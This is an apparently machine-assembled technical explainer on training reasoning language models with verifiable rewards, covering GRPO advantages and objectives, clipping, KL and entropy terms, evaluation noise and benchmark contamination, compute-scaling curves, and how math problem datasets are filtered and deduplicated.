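# Practical choices in training reasoning models with verifiable rewards: problems, sampling and reward design

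## How does training with verifiable rewards work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where there are clear tests of correctness. They apply it late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, often, to imitate worked solutions.

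The check usually covers only the final answer, and the reasoning before it can take any form. Developers therefore need problems with stored answers, but not written-out solutions. The method can only strengthen success that already occurs occasionally, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward on it and so learns nothing from it.

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* started from reinforcement learning on human preferences, in which a second neural network scores each answer, and replaced that network with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training on about 30,000 prompts brought modest gains. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company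 DeepSeek applied it without first training the model to imitate worked solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The base model is the model before this training began. The training step described below uses the settings of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME result above.

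1. The training program draws a batch of problems from the dataset, here 32.
2. The policy writes *n* complete responses to each problem, here 16. Each response, reasoning included, is a rollout, and the *n* rollouts on one problem form a group. They differ because the policy draws its tokens at random. A token limit, at first 32,768, cuts off any rollout that runs too long.
3. A verifier compares each rollout with the problem's reference answer and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0. For mathematics it reads the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box. For code it runs the program against stored tests. It can err in both directions.
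4. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse each rollout scored than its group.
5. An optimiser changes the policy's weights slightly, so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from the others less so.

The next batch of rollouts then comes from the changed policy. DeepSeek made 10,400 such updates.

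*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that sampling takes up the large majority of each training step, because it is the only stage that has to produce text one token at a time. Engineers therefore run sampling in separate software built for speed, which needs a copy of the updated weights before it generates again. They also sample in large batches. DeepSeek drew 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions of 512, with one update per portion. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, did the same. By the sixteenth update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, and the algorithm has to allow for the difference.

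### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the problem may have been easy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that the *Tulu 3* developers used, compares the reward with the prediction of a critic, a second network that estimates what the policy can expect to earn. A critic has to be about as large as the policy. It roughly doubles memory and compute, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, and it becomes unstable when the only signal is a 0 or 1 at the end of a long response. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and takes the group's own average as the standard of comparison:

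$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Every token of rollout $i$ gets the same $A_i$, so a faulty step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the good ones.

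In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

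More generally, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the correct rollouts get an advantage of $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the wrong ones $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Correct rollouts therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer, and a lone correct rollout among eight gets +2.65. The scale of the reward has no effect on the advantages, so rewards of 10 and 0, or +1 and −1 as in DAPO, give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

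Now let all 8 rollouts be wrong, or all 8 right. Every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is zero too, so code needs a guard, usually a tiny constant in the denominator.) Such a zero-variance group costs as much to sample as any other and contributes nothing to the update. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of this outcome is

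$$p^n+(1-p)^n,$$

which for 8 rollouts comes to 10% at $p=0.25$ and 66% at $p=0.05$.

In Verma's first run, the task was so far beyond the base model that the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps. But a model can still learn when a high share of steps provide no learning signal. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run, although the policy was learning steadily from the other steps. Problems that the model always solves also provide no learning signal, and the DAPO team saw their share keep rising during training. The team's program discards zero-variance groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, and samples more problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed results.

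### The full objective

The advantages enter a formula that the optimiser tries to maximise. In the per-token form of *DeepSeekMath*, the usual baseline for later variants, it reads:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_n}{n}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

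$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over problems $q$ and the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- $J_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$, averaged over its tokens.
- $o_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of rollout $i$, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it in that rollout, and $L_i$ is the rollout's length in tokens.
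- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current policy gives the token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability under the policy that wrote the rollout.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the two: 1 if nothing has changed, 1.1 if the token has become 10% more probable.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, often 0.2. The function clip replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit.
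- $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

Averaging over tokens and then over rollouts is one of several ways to average the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective with a single ratio per rollout and no factor $1/L_i$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this factor reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

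**Clipping** keeps one batch from moving the policy too far. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token from a correct rollout brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a wrong one brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limits have no effect at the first update on fresh rollouts, when every ratio of new to old probability is 1, but they matter when several updates reuse the same batch. Because the limits are relative, they leave unlikely tokens less room to rise. In the DAPO team's example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the gain stops, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. The team raised the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which makes the lower limit negative, so it never applies.

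**The KL penalty**, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, holds the policy near the reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The estimate for each token is

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. When a learned reward model does the scoring, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which that model is accurate. Liu and colleagues drop it for RLVR because a rule-based verifier does not lose accuracy in this way. The DAPO team drop it because a policy that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero ($\beta=0.001$) and replaced the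 reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

**Entropy collapse** is a failure in which the policy stops exploring. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$ over the possible next tokens $v$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives only 0.06. The DAPO team found that entropy fell quickly under plain GRPO and that some groups came to consist of nearly identical rollouts, leaving little difference between them to compare. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours spread-out distributions. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two preliminary runs, in which the one with the larger bonus maintained its entropy and scored better on test problems.

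A fall in entropy can be harmless, however, because entropy should drop somewhat as a policy assigns more probability to good answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the link between entropy and performance varies from task to task. *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of agents that search for evidence over many turns, uses the term "premature collapse" only for a sharp fall while the reward is still below the level that training could reach. The right remedy also depends on how hard the problems are. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) got the best reward on easy problems with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, but removed both on hard problems because they destabilised training.

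### Measures of success

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on it that the verifier accepts. In the example above, it was 2 out of 8, or 25%. The pass rate depends on both the model and the problem, so it changes as the policy learns.

Over a whole test set, two summaries are common. Average accuracy over *k* rollouts, or avg@k, is the mean pass rate when the model answers each problem *k* times. The DAPO team report avg@32 on AIME to steady a score that would otherwise jump about from one sampling to the next. The other summary, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. With $m\ge k$ rollouts on a problem, $c$ of them correct, the estimate for that problem is the chance that a random choice of $k$ contains a correct one:

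$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, pass@4 is $1-15/70$, or 79%, while average accuracy is 25%. The difference is large enough that the two shouldn't be confused, but a caption by Cheng and colleagues labels an average over 16 rollouts "pass@16".

Average accuracy measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k measures whether it can find a correct answer in *k* attempts. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 on base models to test whether training can start, since a policy that never samples a correct answer gets no signal. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote among *k* answers but did not change pass@k, so the 7-billion-parameter model became more consistent at giving correct answers it could already find. The researchers suspected that their narrow choice of training questions and simple sampling method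 were part of the reason.

### The compute budget

Because sampling dominates the cost, the number of rollouts is a convenient measure of a run's size. Cheng and colleagues write it as

$$C=B_p\cdot n\cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the group size and $M$ the number of updates. They count rollouts and not tokens because nobody can tell beforehand how long the answers will grow. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the product is 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

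The same budget would have allowed groups of 64 but only 2,600 updates. Larger groups give a steadier average and fewer zero-variance groups, while more updates let the policy learn more often from its own improved attempts. Researchers would need to plot score against compute to tell whether a different split changes the score that training finally approaches or only how fast it gets there.

### The decisions, in order

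An engineer who sets up such a run has to decide:

1. which measurements will show whether one setting beats another, and how long a trial has to run before they can;
2. where the problems come from, and how many to use;
3. how hard they should be for the particular model, and what to do with those it always or never solves;
4. how to divide the sampling budget among problems, rollouts and updates;
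5. how the verifier reads and checks an answer, and how much error to tolerate in it;
6. whether to pay for correct format as well as for correct answers;
7. how to average the loss over short and long rollouts, and which clipping range, KL penalty and entropy bonus to set;
8. where to put the token limit, and what reward to give a rollout that reaches it.

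## How can one tell whether a choice matters?

Suppose an engineer trains the same base model twice, changing one setting, and the second model scores four points higher on AIME. The new setting may have caused the gap, but so may luck in sampling, a prompt that suited one model better, or test problems that appeared in the pretraining data. When researchers retested published models in 2025, many reported gains shrank or disappeared.

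### Small benchmarks

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model solves an average problem with probability $\bar p$ and answers each of $N$ problems once, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/N}$. At 50% accuracy on 30 problems, that is 9.1 points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of almost 13 points, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

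Repeating the test helps, but only with part of the error. With $k$ runs on the same problems, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}+\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving problem $i$. The first term is luck in sampling, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. The second comes from which 30 problems happened to be on the exam, and only more problems can reduce it. (Comparing two models on the same problems cancels some of it, because a hard exam is hard for both.)

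Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the noise by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random generator. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the full spread between runs, since the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points for independent answers to 30 problems. In their results table, the standard deviations for AIME 2024 are mostly between 2 and 8 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8. They recommend using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model.

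They then retested published models under these rules. A selection, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3, trained from it | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained from it | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

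R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1. Most attempts to improve it with reinforcement learning brought no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the clear exception. It scored 8.3 points higher than R1-Distill on AIME 2024, a difference of about three standard errors when each score averages ten runs. Training from a plain base model did better, with a gain of 15 points on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. However, Oat-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to the 2025 exam.

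### Baselines and sampling budgets

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also retested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using one verifier, one family of prompts and 32 answers per problem. On AIME 2024, they got 30.9% for Open-RS3, close to the 29.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found but well below the 46.7% its developers had reported. Polaris-7B fell from 72.6% to 66.5%, although its developers had also averaged over 32 answers. DAPO's model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues warn that these differences mix several causes, because the original reports used different metrics and sampling settings.

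One of those causes is an unequal number of attempts. A paper that reports pass@5 for the trained model and pass@1 for the base model can show a large gain even if training had no effect.

A poorly prompted starting model can also make the gain from training look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the untrained model well below the official ones. In several cases, the trained model scored below a correctly tested starting model. The mistake is easy to make because the right prompt depends on the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 base models lose much of their accuracy on MATH-500 when the question is wrapped in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns. Much of the apparent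 gain from training came from the model adapting to the template. By contrast, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored lower without the template.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports: equal sampling budgets, a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, at least three seeds with error bars, and one test set that shows no sign of leakage. They also want a count of unanswered questions, because a trained model may simply decline less often. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81.

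### Test problems the model has already read

Most open studies of RLVR use Alibaba's Qwen models, which were trained on some of the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Given the first 60% of each AIME problem, it completed 20% of those from 2024 and none from 2025.

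That could also explain Oat-Zero's result on the two exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting during reinforcement learning, but the starting model may already have been trained on part of the older exam. The newer Qwen3 family has this problem too. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 80% of each question, it answered 58% of the questions from MATH-500 and none from AIME 2025.

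If a model can complete a problem from memory, that is good evidence that the text was in its training data, but failure does not prove that the problem was absent, since the data may have included a paraphrase. To avoid this uncertainty, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps. When they trained the Qwen model on these, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance, whereas even random rewards had raised its score on MATH-500.

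An engineer who wants an uncontaminated test must therefore choose between recent competitions, which have few problems, and generated arithmetic, which can supply any number of problems but tests only a narrow skill. Even an uncontaminated benchmark may leave little room for a better method to score higher. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training problems gives nearly the same score as training directly on its test problems.

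If the goal is only to find out which of two settings trains better, one can avoid this problem by holding back some of the training problems and testing on those. The test set can then be large, and anything the base model has memorized is the same for both runs, but the result does not show how well the model would do elsewhere.

### Comparing whole curves

The largest study of training choices, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000. Every 100 updates, they sampled 16 rollouts on each held-back problem. At a pass rate of 0.6, random variation in sampling contributes a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for one pass through an AIME.

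They also compared curves and not single scores. To the pass rate $R$ at compute $C$, measured in GPU-hours, they fitted

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the performance ceiling, which the run approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steep the climb is. Late in the run, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about $2^B$.

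A choice can raise $A$, or it can raise $B$ or lower $C_{\text{mid}}$, which only gets the run to the same place sooner. Two of their actual runs show why the difference matters. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per rollout, they obtained $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$. With a limit of about 32,000, the values were 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.40 (an assumed figure, for illustration), the formula gives:

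| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.548 | 0.430 |
| 16,000 | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| 28,000 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.641 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours the longer limit looks much worse, and at 16,000 it is still behind. The curves cross near 28,000, after which the shorter limit barely improves but the longer one continues to. An engineer with 10,000 GPU-hours should still choose the shorter limit, because the run would end long before it could benefit from the longer limit's higher ceiling.

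To estimate how much two ceilings must differ before the difference counts, Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times without changing anything. The fitted ceiling $A$ varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. Three runs are few, but most papers in this field report no margin at all. The ceilings for the two token limits differ by 0.035, which is more than this margin.

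### The choices that mattered most

The researchers began with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty and with DAPO's wider upper clipping limit. They changed one thing at a time in runs of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, kept whatever worked, and called the result ScaleRL. They name three decisions as the most important: how to handle stale rollouts, which loss to use, and how precisely to compute token probabilities.

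**Stale rollouts.** A rollout is stale when it was generated by an older version of the policy. The usual scheme, with several updates per large batch, produces many stale rollouts, and the sampling or training GPUs may have to wait for each other. PipelineRL instead samples continuously. After each update, the trainer immediately sends the new weights to the sampling GPUs, which use them to continue unfinished rollouts. The trainer pauses only if it gets more than a set number of updates ahead of the sampling GPUs, here eight. Performance improved much faster with PipelineRL because GPUs spent less time idle and the data were fresher.

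The efficiency gain is well supported, but it is less clear whether the handling of stale rollouts also raises the ceiling. The paper's abstract counts it among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, while an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the ceiling. In the final round of tests, going back to the older scheme left $A$ within the margin of error.

**The loss.** In GRPO and DAPO, a token whose probability has moved past the clipping limit drops out of the update. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps every token and limits only its weight. The update follows

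$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of new to old probability, $A_i$ is the advantage (not the ceiling), and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the cap. A third loss, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's loss when the researchers added them to the early baseline.

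CISPO was also easier to set. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave practically the same result, whereas with DAPO's loss, changing the upper clipping limit changed the ceiling. GSPO was also insensitive to its exact setting once the researchers had found the right order of magnitude, but several GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked on the 8-billion-parameter model but not on a larger one.

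**Numerical precision.** Sampling and training run in different software that rounds numbers differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ then differs from 1, and the algorithm treats the rounding error as a change in the policy. The effect is strongest in the model's last layer, which computes the scores that become token probabilities. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain of four and a half times the margin of error.

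### Why the two kinds of test disagree

After assembling the recipe, Khatri and colleagues reverted one choice at a time to its original setting and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours, more than eight days on their 80 GPUs. They fitted each curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked that it predicted the rest. This time the ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, including those of the variants that dropped the precision fix or CISPO and those that reverted the choices on filtering, advantage normalisation, loss averaging or length control. The variants differed in efficiency instead. When a common ceiling was assumed for all runs, $B$ was 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

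The most likely reason is that several parts of the recipe protect against the same problem. DAPO's loss is sensitive to errors in the probability ratio. Higher precision makes these errors smaller, and CISPO tolerates them better. Whichever fix is added first appears to account for the whole improvement. Once both are in place, removing either one makes little difference because the other is still there. A leave-one-out test never removes both, so it cannot measure their combined effect.

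The early baseline was also unstable and began to break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the token limit. The ceiling fitted to such a run partly reflects when the instability starts, so any change that delays it will seem to raise $A$. The early runs were short, too. The final recipe reaches its midpoint at about 2,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 4,000 has only just started to level off, and much of its ceiling has to be extrapolated. The margin of 0.02 comes from long, stable runs and is probably too small for the early ones.

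So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is relevant to someone who runs plain GRPO with a clipped loss. Someone who already uses the full recipe on a model of this size can expect much less from the same fix. But removing the precision fix from the full recipe did hurt performance on a larger mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

Unlike the reversals, changes of scale raised the fitted ceiling. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and the mixture-of-experts model reached 0.710. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch, the second half followed the curve that the researchers had fitted to the first half.

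### Other models and other data

This evidence comes largely from one set of mathematics problems and one main model. In *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert lists the missing comparisons across datasets and base models as the main open questions. He also expects the need for harder data to become a limit as people move to stronger models.

The answers are likely to differ in other settings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, started from contradictory advice in the literature, such as whether to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. They tested common techniques in a single code base on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they used a base model and an aligned one, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason. They trained on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each.

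The effect of most techniques depended on the setting. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the aligned models. Averaging the loss over all tokens helped the base models but did little for the aligned ones. Discarding rollouts that were too long improved short and medium-length reasoning but hardly helped with long reasoning. The aligned models gained only about two points from training, which leaves little room for one technique to beat another. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces conflicting conclusions in this field to how well the model matches the task.

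The authors of *Tricks or Traps* combined two of the techniques into a small recipe called Lite PPO, which has no critic and uses the ordinary clipped PPO loss. It averages the loss over all tokens, and it computes the advantage as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Like GRPO, Lite PPO subtracts the mean reward of the rollouts on the same problem, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This makes a difference for very hard and very easy problems. If only one rollout among eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. Lite PPO gives it 1.75 if the standard deviation of the batch is 0.5, so a single lucky answer has less influence. Lite PPO scored higher on average than both GRPO and DAPO across six mathematics benchmarks.

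That supports starting with a simple recipe, but is weaker evidence than ScaleRL's curves. The six benchmarks include MATH-500, which Qwen models have partly memorized, and several competitions with very few problems. The comparison also gives no fitted ceilings, so the technique that scores best may only learn faster.

### How far a curve can be trusted

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid over the power law common in pretraining because it predicted better. A power law fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, when they left out the first 1,500 hours, and 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off.

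Other researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the gain per unit of log-compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a reference amount. This law has no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with the sigmoid in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued to update 350, at nearly twice the compute.

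The two laws, a straight line and a sigmoid, were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates, and both fitted nearly perfectly. They then diverged, and which one predicted better depended on the training data. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better while the line increasingly overshot.

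The near-tie at the start arises because a sigmoid plotted against log-compute is almost straight around its midpoint, with a slope of $B(A-R_0)/4$ per unit of natural logarithm. A straight stretch determines only a height and a slope, but the sigmoid has three unknowns even when $R_0$ is known. Many different values of the ceiling $A$ therefore fit equally well, and a close fit is no evidence that the estimate of $A$ is right. The estimate becomes reliable only once the curve has visibly begun to bend.

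A team with a modest budget can check this on its own runs by fitting a curve to the first half of each run and seeing whether it predicts the second half. If it doesn't, the team can still tell which setting is better at that budget, but not which would be better with a larger one. How well scores can be predicted also depends on the test. Cheng, Huang and colleagues predicted scores on mathematics benchmarks well at twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable, and scores on single benchmarks were harder to predict than the average.

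## Where do suitable problems come from, and how many are needed?

A training problem for RLVR needs a question that makes sense and a stored answer that a program can compare with the model's. Mathematics questions are plentiful online, but most fail one of these requirements, so building a dataset mostly means discarding problems. How many problems are needed is less clear. Training on a single problem has matched training on more than a thousand, mainly because the model could already do most of what the tests required.

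### From raw questions to a training set

Three open datasets show how much source material is lost before a dataset is finished. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) combined three public collections of mostly human-written problems. To get harder problems, *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) drew mostly on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer forum. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, from the company Skywork AI, started with only the more advanced parts of NuminaMath-1.5, a large public collection.

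| Dataset | Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | Collected | 643,374 |
| | Cleaned source by source | 463,426 |
| | Filtered for form, duplicates and solvability | 204,112 |
| | Rewritten multiple-choice questions added | 251,122 |
| DeepMath-103K | Collected | 2,869,000 |
| | Test problems, easy problems and uncheckable answers removed | 95,000 |
| | Easier problems added from another dataset | 103,000 |
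| Skywork-OR1, mathematics | Collected | 896,000, plus smaller sets |
| | Answers checked, duplicates and test problems removed | 105,000 |
| | Always-solved and never-solved problems removed | about 48,500 (7B model) or 39,200 (32B model) |
| | Unclear or incomplete questions removed | 1,000 to 2,000 fewer |

After collecting the questions, curators remove those in an unsuitable form. A proof can be correct in many ways, and no simple program can check one written in ordinary language. A question in several parts needs a rule for partial credit. Multiple-choice questions are easy to check but easy to guess. A policy that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and GRPO reinforces those correct guesses however bad the reasoning was. Albalak and colleagues' filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions in several parts and 40,509 proofs, with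 some overlap. The filters combined text patterns with a language model, whose prompts the researchers revised by hand until they caught 98% of the unsuitable questions.

Many of the multiple-choice questions came from good competitions, so the team rewrote them as open-ended questions. Llama-3.1-405B extracted the key facts of each question, rephrased it without the options, and judged whether the new version had lost or changed any information. A final check confirmed that the expected answer format was clear. This produced 88,983 candidates. The team then kept only those that a Llama model solved at least once and that the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not solve every time. After the general filters, 47,010 remained. He et al. similarly used GPT-4o to turn chatty forum posts into questions with one answer.

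Duplicates are also a concern because a question that appears five times gets five times the weight. Exact copies made up less than 1% of Big-Math's pool, but the same question with different numbers was more common. To find these, the team converted each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed problems whose embeddings were too similar. The threshold was strict enough to remove some unrelated short problems too. Public datasets also overlap. He and colleagues found that several popular ones contain largely the same problems, while about 82,800 problems in their own dataset appeared in none of the others. Merging public datasets therefore yields fewer distinct problems than the sum of their sizes.

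Training data must also exclude test problems. He et al. used only the training portions of existing collections, yet their raw pool contained matches for 90% of AIME 2024 and 77% of MATH-500. For each question, they retrieved the five most similar test problems by embedding and asked a language model whether any was the same question or a paraphrase. The 90% figure probably overstates how much was copied. One of their published matches pairs a forum question about counting all routes through a 20-by-20 grid with an AIME question about routes that turn exactly four times, and the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to the other. Still, removing too many questions does little harm when millions are available.

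Simpler methods miss more overlap with test sets. Albalak and colleagues looked only for text identical to problems in the test sets of MATH and Omni-MATH, so anyone who evaluates on AIME has to check for overlap again. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open model of that name, the Allen Institute for AI compared runs of eight consecutive tokens and removed training text that contained at least half of a test problem's runs. It ignored runs made up mostly of single characters, since mathematical symbols often match by accident. This method would still miss a thoroughly paraphrased test problem.

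The last step is to confirm the reference answer. He and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve each problem three times and kept the problem only if all three answers agreed with each other and with the original solution, where there was one. Their whole pipeline used 127,000 GPU-hours and cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees. For most of its sources, Big-Math required only that one of two Llama models reach the stored answer at least once. Both checks discard hard problems along with those that have wrong reference answers, because a correct answer that the models never reach looks the same as an error.

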